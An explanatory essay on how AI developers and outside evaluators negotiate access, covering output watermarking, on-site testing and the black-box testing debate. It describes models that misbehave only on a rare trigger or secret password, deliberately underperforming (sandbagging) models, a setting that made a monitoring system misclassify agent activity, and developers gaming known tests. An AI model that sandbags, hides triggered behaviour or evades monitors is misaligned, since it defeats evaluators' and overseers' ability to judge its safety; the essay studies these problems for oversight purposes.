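A ban on training with the outputs hardly limits evaluators' work, provided it leaves them free to train small models that grade answers or detect deception. The contract could forbid training general-purpose models and exempt these tools. The ban gives the developer grounds to sue an evaluator who breaks it, but it wouldn't bind a thief who stole the transcripts.

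Marking outputs can help to trace a leak. A developer could use a secret key to favor half the vocabulary at each step, so that the model picks a favored token 55% of the time instead of 50%. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would then contain about 5,500 favored tokens instead of about 5,000. The standard deviation is only 50, so the mark would be unmistakable. In an answer of 100 tokens, the expected excess and the standard deviation are both five, so the mark would be too weak to detect reliably.

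A developer that keeps query logs can match a leaked transcript to them without any mark, so marking is more useful if the developer has agreed not to keep logs. Marking slightly changes the model's choice of words, so an evaluator should check a sample of results with the mark switched off.

An access agreement also needs a rule for what evaluators may share with others. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should tell their counterparts abroad. Her criteria are whether the information contains trade secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. She concludes that the institutes should not normally share evaluation results with the whole international network of institutes before a model's release, but could decide case by case afterward. An access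 agreement could also set different rules for before and after release, because most of the evaluator's advantage over customers ends at release.

### Testing on the developer's premises

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that hosting evaluators on site allows deeper access with stronger security, since remote testing often exposes login credentials to the internet. Other industries have long let outsiders inspect secrets without taking them away. The paper gives the example of patent lawsuits, in which experts read the other side's source code on its secured computers and can't remove copies.

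It can also improve the tests. During a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR employee discovered that changing one setting caused the company's monitoring system to misclassify the activity of internal AI agents. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

Evaluators on site also learn things by accident. They may overhear a conversation about the next model, or an employee may tell them more over lunch than in a formal interview. The paper recommends keeping evaluators physically separate from unrelated work, screening what they take out, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. It notes that some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

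The paper suggests that evaluators bound by rules such as a waiting period might pose less risk than employees, who may be able to join a rival directly. That is a good argument for individuals, but a weaker one for an organization that evaluates several rival developers at once, as METR does, because a waiting period doesn't stop its staff from using at one company what they learned at another.

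Running the evaluators' software on the developer's servers also creates a technical risk. Carlini's team cites earlier research in which an attacker on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. The developer should therefore run the evaluators' software on separate machines from the model.

The main risk to evaluators is that the developer may see their tests. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and cut their emissions only then. A developer that knows the questions could similarly raise a model's score without making the model safer. If evaluators keep only a summary, they also can't prove later that the developer's account of the results is wrong.

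Often only some of the access needs to move on site. Under the extended agreement, the developer could keep the raw traces and the helpful-only version on its own servers and let evaluators take ordinary transcripts away. Evaluators could search and read the traces and query the helpful-only version there, but could not download either. The score for training material would fall from 2 to 1. The score for harmful answers would remain 2, though evaluators could take away only what they remember. They could not analyze the traces with their own tools unless the developer let them install those tools on its machines.

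### The dispute over black-box testing

Developers have reason to limit what outsiders see. Bucknall's team cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leaked design could save a rival a lot of money. Thurnherr points out that leaked test results could steer competitors toward research they hadn't considered promising.

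Some researchers also defend black-box testing on its merits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box testing works for any model design, shows how the system behaves in practice and carries less risk than deeper access.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that querying a model is useful but argue that it can't support strong claims about safety. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so the results depend on which ones the evaluator chooses. Evaluators who see only the final output also can't tell whether the model is safe or an external filter is catching its harmful answers. Researchers used the internals of open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2.

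A later mathematical argument supports Casper's team. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only in circumstances that rarely occur during testing. If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating those circumstances, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of missing them. According to the paper, choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't remove the problem. Running ten times as many tests would nearly eliminate the risk in this example, but not if the trigger were a secret password that nobody would guess.

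Looser limits on queries and outputs would solve only part of this problem. Log-probabilities reveal rare answers only to the questions an evaluator asks, so they can't expose a model that behaves normally except in response to a question nobody asks. To find such behavior, evaluators need to examine the model's internals or learn how the developer trained it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that developers rarely allowed either.

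Deeper access does not guarantee success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team trying to identify deliberately underperforming models classified one of five correctly, and two of five when it could also train the models.

The evaluators have the better case against tight limits on reasoning traces and token budgets, because such limits weaken the tests considerably and a developer can protect most of the sensitive information by controlling where the transcripts go. Developers have the better case for restricting logit bias, since evaluators can usually do without it. A developer that lets evaluators inspect the model's activations has little reason to restrict log-probabilities, because the evaluators can already see the length of the model's internal vectors.

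Much of the remaining disagreement is about who decides what evaluators get. Bucknall's team observes that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually decline the evaluation. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers object to specific requests and having someone else rule on the objections. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would have developers grant any additional information evaluators request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they would share with the evaluators. An agreement that includes both rules could start with tight limits and loosen them when a test requires it.
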